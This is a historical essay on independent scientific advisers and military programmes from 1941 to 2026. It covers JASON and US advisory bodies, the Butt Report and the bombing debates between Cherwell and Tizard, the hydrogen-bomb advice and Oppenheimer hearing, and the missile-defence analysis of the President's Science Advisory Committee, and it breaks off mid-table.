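# Independent scientific advisers and unwelcome findings about military programmes, 1941 to 2026

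## Who advises militaries on science, and how to judge their candour

Independent scientific advisers are researchers from outside a government department who tell it whether a technical project works or could work. A military project may be a bombing campaign, a missile defence, a warhead or a field sensor. Governments came to rely on such advisers during the Second World War, and the United States has since set up several kinds of standing body to supply them. The hard cases arise when the findings are unwelcome. The sponsor, the office that commissions and pays for a study, often runs the project being studied, and its chiefs may already have promised that project to a president or Congress.

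How much pressure a sponsor can put on a panel depends largely on who picks the members, who pays, and who writes the charge, the written question that the panel must answer (also called its terms of reference). It also depends on who owns the report, meaning who decides whether to publish, cut or withhold it, and on whether a second audience (a reader other than the sponsor, such as Congress or the public) can lawfully receive the finding. The main American bodies differ on nearly all of these points.

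| Body | Who picks members | Who sets the charge | Who pays | Who owns the report | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JASON | Existing members | Sponsor and JASON together, sometimes on orders from Congress | Sponsoring agencies, through a contractor | Sponsor | Sponsor, and others if the sponsor agrees |
| Defense Science Board and service boards | Pentagon or service leaders | The same leaders | The department | The department | The department, and the public if it releases a version |
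| Presidential committees | President | President, White House staff or the committee | White House or a federal agency | President | President, and others on release |
| National Academies | The Academies | Sponsor and Academies together, often on orders from Congress | Mostly federal agencies | The Academies | Sponsor and public |
| Professional societies | The society | The society | The society, sometimes with grants | The society | Anyone |
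| Congressional offices | The office | Committees of Congress | Congress | The office, under congressional rules | Congress, and usually the public |

Pentagon boards are the advisers closest to their sponsor. The most senior was the Defense Science Board (DSB), which was 70 years old when it ended, according to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary in charge of the Pentagon, ordered its merger with the younger Defense Innovation Board, according to the War Department (2026), as the Pentagon is now called. The armed services also have their own boards. The Department of the Air Force appointed 14 people to its board in July 2026, according to Smith's *DAF Names 14 Scientific Advisory Board Members* (2026). In *JASON past, present, and future*, the science writer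 Ann Finkbeiner (2011) noted that the Pentagon chooses such advisers itself and often takes them from the defence industry. People who have built radars know where radars fail, but their employers may hold, or want, a contract on the programme under review.

A presidential science committee advises the president, who can overrule the Pentagon. The President's Science Advisory Committee did so from 1957 to 1973, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology is a later body of the same kind. A president may still be unwilling to listen, because a president may have a larger public stake in a weapon than any general has.

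The National Academies, which hold a congressional charter to advise the government, give sponsors less influence over the text. Federal agencies pay for most of the work, but the National Academies say outside sponsors have no control over a study once its task and budget are final. Committee members serve without pay, gather evidence in public meetings and deliberate in private. Experts whose names the committee does not know then review the draft. Under the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, neither the sponsor nor the public may have the report before it clears that review. The National Academy of Engineering explains that the committee must respond to the reviewers but need not agree with them, and that independent monitors examine the response. These steps take time. Finkbeiner observed that Academies reports can take years and that the Academies prefer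 unclassified work, which are both handicaps when the question concerns a secret weapon.

A professional society such as the American Physical Society needs no government sponsor. It can choose its own question and panel and publish the answer. It may lack secret data, and if its panel does obtain such data, government security reviewers will want to see the draft. Congressional offices, including the Office of Technology Assessment (1972 to 1995) and the Government Accountability Office, work for the legislators who approve the funding.

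### How JASON works

JASON fits none of these patterns. By Finkbeiner's account, around 20 physicists, most of them theorists, got together in January 1960 to advise a government still alarmed by the Soviet satellite Sputnik. (*JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts the start in 1959.) The name is not an acronym. Mildred Goldberger, who was married to one of the founders, took it from the Greek myth because she found the Pentagon's choice, Project Sunrise, too bland.

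The group's defining rule is that existing members, not the sponsor, choose new ones. According to SNAC's archival catalogue entry, *JASON Defense Advisory Group*, a steering committee makes the decision. Members can stay as long as they like unless the committee asks them to leave. JASON lost its main sponsor in 2002 by keeping the rule. The argument for it, in the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020), is that no official can tilt a study by appointing political allies or people with doubtful qualifications. The obvious worry is that the membership will be too narrow. Even after decades of recruiting biologists, computer scientists and oceanographers, half the members in 2011 were physicists and only a tenth were women.

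Most JASON members have university jobs. Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002) counted about 50 members, all of them tenured professors at major research universities; other counts run from 30 to 60. Tenured professors do not depend on the Pentagon for their living, and JASON's daily fee is too small to change that. The fee was $850 in 2004, or about $25,000 for six five-day weeks, and Finkbeiner reported that members could earn ten times as much by consulting for industry. Their independence has limits, however. JASON relies on fees from the agencies it advises, and according to SNAC it holds its summer meetings at the offices of General Atomics, a defence and energy contractor in La Jolla, California.

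A JASON study usually begins with a question from one of five to ten government sponsors. JASON wants the question to be specific and answerable, and it declines to advise on policy. The question is negotiated, and in 2019 the negotiation included both the agency under review and the Senate committee that had requested the study. The committee had told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, to have JASON assess the agency's research on the ageing of plutonium. JASON explained in its letter report that the request was too wide for one summer, so the NNSA, JASON and the committee's staff agreed to split it into two phases. JASON occasionally sets its own question, as it did in 2020 for a report on reopening university laboratories during the pandemic.

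From mid-June to early August, JASON's members, who hold high security clearances, work out their answers from equations and first principles, and occasionally from experiments. A secret draft cannot go to outside referees like a journal article, so a study's main critics before delivery are the other members. Finkbeiner found that the group's value to both sponsors and members rests on "long, argumentative interactions", which is why JASON dislikes people attending for only part of the summer.

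JASON's finished report goes to the sponsor, who is free to ignore it. The group is paid through the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit contractor, and a single Pentagon contract has usually covered its work for every other agency as well. Congress endorsed this arrangement in its *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019). The arrangement is cheap (about $7 million a year in 2019, according to POGO), but it depends on one contract. When the Pentagon ended that contract in 2019, as WAMC's *After Pentagon Ends Contract, Top-Secret Scientists Group Vows To Carry On* reported, JASON had no other way to collect the funds it needed, even from agencies that still wanted its advice.

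Sponsors can withhold the reports they own, and they do so for reasons besides protecting secrets. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that the Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified JASON report on crop forecasting that it had sponsored in 2016. The department's lawyers called the report part of its internal deliberations. A 2018 study of satellite performance became classified only after somebody asked for a copy. Congress ordered a further JASON study of plutonium pits, the cores of the first stage of nuclear weapons, but the cover of the summary by JASON (2026) restricts it to the NNSA and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists requested the summary and complained in *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* that everything on the pages was blacked out, although they were marked unclassified. The full text came out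 that August, according to the group's *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026).

### What the Federal Advisory Committee Act requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 to limit the number of advisory panels in the executive branch and to let outsiders see what they did. The act, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2024), covers any group that the President or an agency has "established or utilized" to obtain advice. Such a committee must have a written charter on file with Congress before it may meet. Its members' points of view must be fairly balanced, and it must have safeguards against improper influence from special interests or from the official who appoints the members. It must announce its meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and make its papers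 available. It expires after two years unless it is renewed or a statute provides otherwise.

Secrecy limits several of these duties. An agency head may close a meeting by giving written reasons under the federal open-meetings law, and the committee then has to give the public only a yearly summary. The Pentagon's new board met in closed session for three full days in May 2026, according to the Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026). Subcommittees that report only to a parent committee are exempt from most of the rules, which matters for the DSB because it did much of its work in task forces.

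A committee can be balanced without being independent. Under the current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the agency head normally appoints the members, and whoever appointed them can dismiss them at will. A federal officer approves the agenda, attends every meeting and may adjourn any of them. Presidential committees have more freedom because no officer needs to approve their agenda. Within a year of receiving a public report from one of these committees, the President must also tell Congress what action will be taken or explain why there will be none.

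The act exempts committees of the Central Intelligence Agency and the Federal Reserve, committees made up wholly of federal employees, and committees of the Director of National Intelligence where the director finds that security rules out compliance. It also leaves out two kinds of group that matter more here, in both cases because the government does not control them. The regulations define a "utilized" committee as one that the government actually manages or controls. The Pentagon creates its boards, fills them and approves their agendas, so the act applies to them. It does not apply to a group that a private body creates and runs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) gave a contractor as an example of such a body, and the 2025 text keeps the test without the example. JASON fits that description because it created itself, picks its own members and works through MITRE.

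Congress set separate rules for the National Academies in 1997. An agency may use an Academies committee's advice only if no agency managed or controlled the committee. In return, the U.S. Code requires the Academies to publish the names of proposed members and take comments on them, disclose any conflict of interest they cannot avoid, and name the principal outside reviewers afterwards. They must also publish the final report, or a shortened version if the full one contains secrets. JASON's sponsor does not appoint its members either, but FACA places no matching duties on JASON, and the public has no right to read its reports.

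### Four questions to ask of each case

Candour means stating a technical finding plainly to the reader who least wants it, whether or not that reader then heeds it. Capture means that an adviser's findings, questions or silences come to serve the sponsor or an interested industry. To tell which of them a given episode shows, one has to ask four things:

1. Did the panel say it, in words that the sponsor could not mistake?
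2. Was it right, on the evidence of the time and on what came out later?
3. Did the finding reach someone who could act on it?
4. What followed, for the programme and for the advisers?

A panel of advisers is candid if it states its findings plainly, even if they are wrong or never released. If a sponsor buries a plain finding, the fault lies with the report's owner, not the panel. Capture by a sponsor can be harder to spot, because it may lie in the questions the panel is given. A panel asked only how to build a weapon, and never whether the weapon can work, may answer every question honestly and still serve the sponsor.

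Government officials gave Finkbeiner a hypothetical case that shows why candour is hard to judge. An agency director wants a technology that turns out not to work. The agency's own board hesitates to reject it and recommends further research. The director suspects the board is being polite and asks JASON. One sponsor said that handing JASON an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion". But further research is sometimes the right advice. The board has failed in candour only if its members believed the technology would not work and did not say so, and an outsider who has only the report can seldom know what they believed.

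A real case from the same article illustrates these questions fairly well. JASON studied an army rail gun, which uses electric current to drive a projectile along metal rails. It found that the gun could outrange conventional artillery but that shrinking it to fit a tank would take too many unlikely breakthroughs. The finding reached the Pentagon's research chief, who cancelled the programme. It is hardest to check whether JASON was right, because nobody tests a cancelled gun. Advice against a programme tends to be tested in the field only when officials ignore it.

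It also matters how much advisers stood to lose by delivering a finding. In 2008 JASON told intelligence officials that proposed applications of high-frequency gravitational waves were "fundamentally wrong" and posed no security threat. The finding was blunt, but no service chief's career depended on gravitational waves. A better test of candour is advice on a flagship programme, a costly project to which military or political leaders have publicly committed themselves.

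### The reports nobody has seen

Most of the evidence for judging JASON's candour is not public. POGO put JASON's output at 12 to 15 reports a year, which implies 720 studies over six decades at the lower rate, or nearly 1,000 from 1960 to 2026 at the higher. Some years were busier, and the summer of 1994 alone had 25 topics. The fullest public collection, the Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports*, has roughly 180 entries, several of them only summaries or redacted copies, so the public can see perhaps a quarter of the work at best. The Federation estimates there that about half of all JASON reports are unclassified. That would be 360 on the lower total, so about half of the unclassified reports are also missing from its list. Finkbeiner estimates that a larger share, half to three-quarters, is classified.

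Historians and journalists retell perhaps a dozen of these studies, or about one in sixty. If all twelve were candid and nothing were known about the other 708, the share of candid reports could be anywhere from 1.7% to 100%. More famous cases would hardly narrow that range, because they are not a random sample. Quarrels over advice lead to hearings, leaks and memoirs, but a report is likely to stay in a safe if the panel quietly told its sponsor what the sponsor hoped to hear, or if an official quietly took its blunt advice.

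The people involved cannot fill the gap in the record either. JASON does not formally track what becomes of its studies. Its members guess that they have saved the government billions of dollars on technologies that would not have worked, and its sponsors praise its objectivity but prefer to speak in generalities. Both groups have reasons to think well of the arrangement. Pentagon boards are similarly hard to judge when they meet in closed session. The Academies and the professional societies publish far more than JASON, so their fuller record is not evidence that they were more candid.

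## British bombing and the American hydrogen bomb, 1941 to 1954

The British and American governments have released most of the papers on two early quarrels over scientific advice. The British quarrel was over whether night bombers were hitting Germany and whether enough of them could end the war, and the American one was over whether to build a hydrogen bomb.

### The Butt Report

By 1941 the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command was flying against Germany almost entirely at night, because its bombers could not survive German fighters by day. It judged its results largely by what returning crews reported. Even so, its commander, Sir Richard Peirse, estimated in October 1940 that only one aircraft in three attacked its primary target on shorter raids and one in five on longer ones, according to the official history, Webster and Frankland's *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945*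 (1961).

Lord Cherwell, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, had these estimates checked. He was Winston Churchill's personal scientific adviser and ran a statistical section that Churchill kept on as prime minister. The Centre for Scientific Archives describes the section as "an independent department outside the normal machinery of government". Cherwell assigned the check to David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet secretariat who worked as his assistant. Butt was not an outside scientist, and there was no panel, so his limited independence came from working for Cherwell, who did not answer to the Air Ministry.

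Some bombers carried a camera that took a picture as the crew released the bombs. If an analyst could match the ground in the picture to a map, he could tell where the aircraft had really been. Butt compared 633 of these photographs from June and July 1941 with the crews' claims and the squadrons' written summaries. He counted an attack as successful if the aircraft had come within five miles of its target. This was a generous test, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers more than 75 square miles, much of it open country.

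| Target or conditions | Share within five miles, among aircraft recorded as attacking |
|---|---|
| All targets | One in three |
| French ports | Two in three |
| Germany as a whole | One in four |
| The Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district | One in ten |
| Full moon | Two in five |
| No moon | One in fifteen |

Counting every aircraft that set out, not just those whose crews claimed an attack, cuts these shares by a further third, to about two in nine overall. Butt acknowledged that a banking aircraft or a late flare could make a photograph misleading, and that crews had taken nearly half the pictures at some moment other than bomb release. He kept those pictures because he could still compare the aircraft's true position with the one the navigator had worked out.

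Bomber Command's senior officers did not believe Butt's findings. Peirse thought that so low a success rate could not have caused the known damage in Germany. Air Vice-Marshal Carr, a bomber group commander, argued that a crew might have hit the target without photographing it. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby pointed to bad weather in the two months studied and to the small sample, about a tenth of sorties. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, but Sir Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later wrote that the best crews got them. The objections about weather and sampling were reasonable, but the rate over the Ruhr was only one in ten, and those factors would have had to distort it greatly to hide an acceptable one. Post-war studies supported Butt's conclusion, finding that 49% of the bombs the Command dropped between May 1940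 and May 1941 fell in open country.

Within weeks, the finding reached people who could act on it. Cherwell told Churchill that the figures were striking however inaccurate they might be, and Churchill sent the report to Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, as "a very serious paper". Portal also doubted the numbers, but he agreed that night navigation was perhaps his greatest operational problem. Until then the air force had worried mainly about aiming, but an aiming error of a few hundred yards hardly matters when the aircraft is more than five miles from its target.

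Portal turned to operational research, better training, new tactics and radio aids, some of which engineers had nearly finished before Butt began. Gee, a system that let navigators fix their position from radio signals, came into use in March 1942. Progress was slow, and between 5 and 18 April the Command made eight raids on Cologne, Dortmund, Hamburg and Essen with results that the Government of Canada's official history calls "every bit as bad as before". The Pathfinder Force, whose crews found the target and marked it with flares for the rest, began operating in August.

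Butt's figures also influenced the choice of target, because if crews could not find a railway yard at night, only a whole town remained. Webster and Frankland suspected that the Air Staff had kept up precision bombing for longer than it thought worthwhile, because bombing whole towns needed a far larger force and doubts about accuracy made ministers reluctant to pay for one. In September 1941 the Air Staff asked for that force. Its planners wanted to drop a ton of bombs a month for every 800 people in 43 German towns, the rate they had worked out for the German raid on Coventry. The towns held 15 million people, so this meant 18,750 tons a month. The planners assumed that only a quarter of the aircraft would attack the target, so the force would have to carry 75,000 tons. At three tons an aircraft and 100 sorties a month from each squadron of 16, that required 4,000 heavy bombers. In 1942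 the Command seldom had many more than 400 front-line aircraft.

Churchill replied that perfect accuracy would be worth as much as a force four times the size, and that it was "very disputable" whether bombing alone could decide the war. Portal answered that British strategy and aircraft production already depended on bombing, and that if the prime minister had lost faith in it he would need another plan at once. Churchill kept the policy but warned Portal against expressing his confidence "in terms of arithmetic".

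### Cherwell's arithmetic and Tizard's reply

The arithmetic came back six months later, this time from Cherwell. In February 1942 the Air Staff had ordered Bomber Command to attack German towns as such. The Admiralty wanted long-range aircraft for the war against submarines, however, and the government had told Parliament that the bombing policy was under review. On 30 March Cherwell sent Churchill a short minute that Webster and Frankland print in full. It has five steps:

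1. In British towns, a ton of bombs on a built-up area had demolished 20 to 40 houses and driven 100 to 200 people from home.
2. Each new bomber would fly about 14 raids in its life and carry about three tons each time, or some 40 tons in all.
3. On built-up areas, those 40 tons would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.
4. Factories would deliver about 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943, and half of their bombs would fall on built-up areas.
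5. Some 22 million Germans lived in 58 towns of more than 100,000 people, and most of them would lose their homes.

Cherwell did not state the final total. Multiplying 10,000 bombers by 40 tons and dividing by two gives 200,000 tons, which at his rate would displace 20 to 40 million people. Even a reader without inside knowledge could see one flaw in the third step. It assumes that every ton lands on houses still standing, although later bombs would often hit ruins.

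The value of the whole plan depended on his next claim, which was about morale. He argued that people in Hull had shown signs of strain after losing a tenth of their houses, and that Germany's towns would suffer ten times as much. "There seems little doubt that this would break the spirit of the people", he wrote. Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, the scientists running the survey of Hull and Birmingham, finished their report nine days after Cherwell's minute. They found no evidence that morale had broken in either town, and Zuckerman later complained that Cherwell had reversed their conclusion.

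That charge is a little too strong. The same report estimated that a complete breakdown would probably require raids five times as intense as any in Britain, and Cherwell was promising ten times the harm. But the fivefold figure was weakly supported, as earlier drafts had the same sentence with a blank for the number. In a letter to the *Times* (1961), Bernal wrote that Cherwell had inferred from Birmingham's resilience that German cities needed much heavier bombing, and contrasted this with Tizard's careful logic. Zuckerman replied (1961) that this was unfair to Cherwell.

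Sir Henry Tizard was a chemist who had advised the air force since before the war. In a memorandum of 20 April he disputed the number of tons that would be dropped, but not the claim about houses destroyed per ton. The production programme called for 8,115 aircraft for Bomber Command, but in his experience factories delivered only 85% of such programmes. Bombers were expected to last 14 raids, so they could not all fly that many by mid-1943 unless Germany had shot down the entire new force by then, leaving Britain no stronger than before. He expected only a quarter of the bombs to hit a town, because Gee had a short range, Germany would learn to jam it, and better radar was a year away.

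| | Cherwell | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| New bombers by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Bombs carried to Germany | 400,000 tons | 200,000 tons |
| Share landing on towns | Half | A quarter |
| Bombs landing on towns | 200,000 tons | 50,000 tons |
| Harm compared with British towns | Ten times Hull | Three or four times Hull and Birmingham |

Tizard concluded that the bombing would be "most damaging" but not decisive by the middle of 1943. He told the air minister, Sir Archibald Sinclair, that he did not fundamentally disagree with the bombing policy. He feared that Britain might lose the war at sea while it waited for a force large enough to make the policy work. The Spectator (1965) likewise attributed his objection to a study of results and not to humanitarian feeling. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who directed operational research at the Admiralty, supported him. Both men thought that aircraft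 would do more good against submarines, which was also the conclusion the Admiralty wanted.

Cherwell replied to Tizard on 22 April 1942, giving some ground on the calculations but keeping his conclusion. He explained that he had used the round figure of 10,000 bombers partly to spare Churchill the arithmetic, and argued that even Tizard's lower tonnage would be catastrophic for Germany. The two were to some extent arguing about different questions, since bombing could be catastrophic for the people under it and still fail to end the war in the time available.

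Popular accounts give neat figures for the error in Cherwell's estimate. In Spartacus Educational's *Henry Tizard*, Tizard finds it five times too high, Blackett six times and the post-war bombing survey ten times. Tizard's own memorandum implies a factor of four, and the factor of ten is even less reliable. Writing to Cherwell's biographer, the Earl of Birkenhead (1961), Zuckerman traced it to a lecture that Blackett had given in Tizard's memory. He added that the American survey's report on housing contained nothing about an overestimate by Cherwell. Birkenhead (1961) was sure that the novelist C. P. Snow, whose book made the quarrel famous, had taken the figure from the same lecture. Blackett may well have calculated it from real damage figures, but it vindicates him as well as Tizard.

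The surveys addressed broader questions. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey produced some two hundred reports on Germany, although its staff could not visit targets in Russian-held territory. It judged Allied air power decisive in western Europe but allowed that commanders might have used it better. Zuckerman directed the British counterpart, which concluded in 1946 that the emphasis on morale had needlessly prolonged the war. He had argued for other targets since 1943, so he was not a neutral judge. Events had already settled the point Tizard disputed, since German morale did not break by the middle of 1943 and the war in Europe lasted until May 1945.

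Cherwell prevailed partly because he had direct access to Churchill, who routinely read his minutes and circulated this one to the Defence Committee. Tizard sent his memorandum to Sinclair, whose ministry ran the bombers, and to Cherwell, whose calculation he was correcting. Webster and Frankland judged that Cherwell had much more influence on the prime minister than Tizard did. Cherwell's advice also supported existing policy. The order to bomb towns had been issued six weeks before he wrote, the factories were already committed, and Britain had no other way to strike at Germany itself. Sinclair and Portal called his calculation "simple, clear and convincing", subject to conditions on production, losses, accuracy and diversions that covered most of what Tizard went on to question.

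In April 1942 the government asked a judge, Sir John Singleton, for an independent opinion on what bombing would achieve over the next 6, 12 and 18 months. He reported in May that bombing alone would not win the war but might be decisive if Russia held out, and that he could not predict its effects without knowing how Russia would fare. The navy's chief quoted the report against the air force, and Portal replied that the report proved nothing. Ten days after Singleton reported, Harris sent about a thousand bombers to Cologne, using training crews to make up the number. The raid heavily damaged around a third of the city and did more for Bomber Command's future than any of the calculations.

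### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

American scientists had a more formal channel. The General Advisory Committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency responsible for nuclear weapons. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the Commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would draw most of its energy from the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, while the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

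None of the eight would endorse the proposal, but they supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report, the General Advisory Committee (1949) urged the Commission to study new plants for bomb material, intensify work on atomic weapons for the battlefield, and pursue boosters, which use a little fusion fuel to strengthen an ordinary atomic bomb.

The committee's technical case rested on uncertainty. An atomic bomb would have to ignite the deuterium, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a scarcer form of hydrogen that reactors must make. Nobody could tell from theory whether a given design would ignite, and only exploding one would settle it. The Commission might need many tests to find a design that worked or to learn that none could. Even so, the committee gave an imaginative effort "a better than even chance" of success within five years. This estimate is good evidence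 of candour, because it weakened the case all eight members wanted to make.

The military case against the Super began with its size. It would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing bomb but devastate only 20 to 100 times the area, because the radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, and the area with its two-thirds power. The committee could not say whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs, and it saw no economic case for a small one. A large one would be too big for any purely military target. The members argued that if the Soviet Union built and used such a weapon, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its stock of atomic bombs.

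The moral objections are mostly in two annexes, labelled "majority" and "minority", although both groups opposed the crash programme. Oppenheimer, the Harvard president James Conant and four others signed the majority annex. They called the Super a possible "weapon of genocide" whose dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and they wanted the United States to renounce it unconditionally. In the minority annex, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi used harsher words, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal was less absolute. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it, and they thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke that pledge.

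When a panel mixes physics with ethics, its opponents can dismiss the physics as a cover for the ethics. The committee kept the two fairly separate, with the technical account in the main text and the members' recommendations in separate signed statements. It also asked the government to release enough information for a public statement, but the report itself remained secret until 1974.

The Commission referred the question to the president. Its members explained, in a report printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that they could not finally resolve it themselves. The physicist Edward Teller had made a serious argument for building the bomb. He told Fermi in 1945 that if it was possible, nobody could prevent it, and Americans could only delay it by some years. Early in 1950 President Truman overruled the committee and ordered the work to go ahead.

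For a year the committee's technical doubts looked justified. In August 1950 the weapon designers at Los Alamos wrote in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* that it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible or economically sensible. Above all, they did not know whether a fusion flame would travel down a cylinder of pure deuterium, or how much tritium it would take to start one.

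In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design in which radiation from the atomic explosion first compresses a separate stage of fusion fuel. Compressed fuel burns far more readily, which largely solved the old design's worst problem. According to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*, Oppenheimer dropped his opposition mainly because he now thought the Soviet Union was bound to build a hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first in 1952, well within the committee's five years. By Milestone's dating, the Soviet Union followed in 1955, sooner than the majority had thought likely.

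The new design overturned the technical case against the Super, but not the military or moral case. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reviewed the record in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and judged the committee's advice to have been basically correct. His judgement carries weight because he had made such bombs. Nobody can check the central part of it, though, because nobody knows how Soviet leaders would have answered an American offer to abstain.

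### The Oppenheimer hearing

In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. The charges included his associations with Communists before and during the war, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Roger Robb, the Commission's lawyer, questioned him about the 1949 report line by line.

Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* printed part of the questioning, in which Oppenheimer testified that the committee had made clear to the Commission that its opposition could not be unqualified and permanent. Robb, the Commission's lawyer, then read him a sentence from the annex he had signed, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced". Asked whether that opposed only a crash programme, Oppenheimer conceded that it opposed the programme itself. Robb also challenged his recollection that the committee had been surprisingly unanimous. Oppenheimer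 had tried to soften a blunt document later, and this hurt him as a witness. But the document was confidential advice that the Commission had asked for, and Robb was now using it as evidence against him.

The three-man security board voted two to one against Oppenheimer and counted his conduct over the hydrogen bomb among its reasons. The commissioners then revoked his clearance by four votes to one. They cited his character and associations and did not rely on his 1949 advice about the bomb, so he did not lose his clearance for that advice alone. But the government's lawyer had spent so long on the advice that few scientists can have missed the connection.

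Vannevar Bush, who had run American war research, warned the board during the hearing that no such body should judge a man's fitness to serve by the strong opinions he had expressed. Ward Evans, the chemist who cast the board's dissenting vote, worried about the effect on American science. Any such effect is hard to measure, because advice that a frightened scientist keeps to himself leaves no record. Not everyone who had signed was punished. Rabi had signed the harsher of the two annexes, and by 1954 he was the committee's chairman. Still, the case showed how much power a government has over even its most eminent adviser, because a scientist without a clearance cannot see the secret work on which the government wants advice.

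On 16 December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, annulled the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against him. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) cited a flawed process that had broken the Commission's own regulations, and later evidence of bias. Senator Patrick Leahy called the hearing "manifestly unjust and unethical", as Vermont Business Magazine's *Leahy on DOE's decision to vacate flawed 1954 decision* reported.

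## The President's Science Advisory Committee and missile defence, 1957 to 1973

When Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, the White House already had a science committee that it hardly used. Harry Truman had set it up in 1951 inside the Office of Defense Mobilization. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) reports that its members nearly resigned together because Truman never asked for their advice. Dwight Eisenhower paid it little more attention until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Eleven days after the launch, the committee's chairman, I. I. Rabi, urged Eisenhower to appoint a full-time science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took the job, and the group moved into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

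The armed services already had their own scientists. The historian Alex Roland, in his introduction to Lester's *The Papers of the President's Science Advisory Committee, 1957-1961* (1986), described their advice as "bent to the disparate purposes of the various services". In November 1957, for example, the army asked for $6.7 billion to turn its anti-aircraft missile into a defence against ballistic missiles, according to the physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel in *Advice and Dissent* (1974). The air force cast doubt on the army's design and within days announced its own. Eisenhower thought most people who came to him about such things were pleading for their own interests, and he trusted "my scientists" because they seemed to have none. After consulting them, he turned down the army's request.

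The scientists did not oppose missile defence at first. A White House *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records Rabi telling Eisenhower, a few weeks after Sputnik, that the country should start developing a missile defence at once, mainly to protect its bombers. Some of the advisers came from industry rather than universities. The committee included James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, which was designing the army's system, and its missile defence panel included an executive of Hughes Aircraft.

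The panels did most of the technical work. Because they worked for the president, they received briefings on secret programmes from the armed services and their contractors, and could hear from rivals. The missile defence panel, under Jerome Wiesner of MIT, heard from the Bell engineers designing the army's defence and from the air force contractors designing decoys to get American missiles past a Soviet defence. It also saw cost studies by Bell, the army and the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon analysis office. In June 1959 Killian and Wiesner took the panel's conclusions to Eisenhower in person, according to the committee's *Warning and Defense in the Missile Age* (1959).

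### Decoys, radars and cost

The army's system, Nike-Zeus, used radar to track an incoming warhead and guide an interceptor close to it, where the interceptor's own nuclear warhead would explode. The President's Science Advisory Committee's *Report of the AICBM Panel* (May 1959) called the system "appallingly complex". The panel thought it could work against a simple attack, but doubted that a Soviet attack would be simple.

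Above the atmosphere there is no air drag, so a light decoy and a heavy warhead released at the same speed follow the same path. If the decoy also reflects radar like a warhead, the defender cannot tell them apart. Once they enter the atmosphere, drag slows the decoy more than the warhead, but this separates them only late in their fall. Arthur Kantrowitz, whose group designed American decoys, was convinced that he could make ones that no known radar technique would identify above 170,000 feet. Each would weigh 2 to 4% as much as the nose cone it imitated. To save a city, the defender might have to destroy the warhead above 70,000 feet. A warhead falls through the 100,000 feet in between in roughly ten seconds.

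An attacker could also break up the rocket's empty fuel tank, at almost no cost, into hundreds of fragments that would travel with the warhead. That November, in its second *Report of the AICBM Panel*, the panel estimated that 5 to 30 unidentified objects would accompany each warhead, in addition to the fragments.

The radars also had weaknesses. A nuclear explosion at high altitude knocks electrons off air molecules, creating a charged cloud that absorbs and bends radio waves. The interceptor's own warhead could do this, so a successful shot might prevent the radars from detecting the next missile. Higher frequencies are less affected, but the transmitter tubes for them were about three years away. The antennas could withstand a blast pressure of only about two pounds per square inch, so a near miss would destroy them.

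Even without decoys, an attacker could overwhelm the interceptors by sending many missiles at once. Panofsky (1961), in *Limited Deployment, NIKE-ZEUS*, gave an example on the panel's behalf. Two batteries of 12 interceptors each defend a city against 12 missiles arriving together, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. The defenders can fire two interceptors at each missile, so each missile has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of getting through. The chance of stopping all 12 is 0.96¹², or about 61%, which leaves an almost 40% chance that at least one warhead gets through.

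If each warhead comes with five decoys, the low end of the panel's estimate, the same 24 interceptors face 72 objects. If the defenders pick targets at random, four interceptors on average will go to real warheads, about three of those will work, and about nine warheads will reach the city. The defenders would need 144 interceptors to fire twice at every object.

The Weapons Systems Evaluation Group had expressed this problem as an exchange rate, the amount the defender spends to destroy a missile for every dollar the attacker spends to send it.

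| Conditions of attack | Defender's cost per attacker's dollar |
|---|---|
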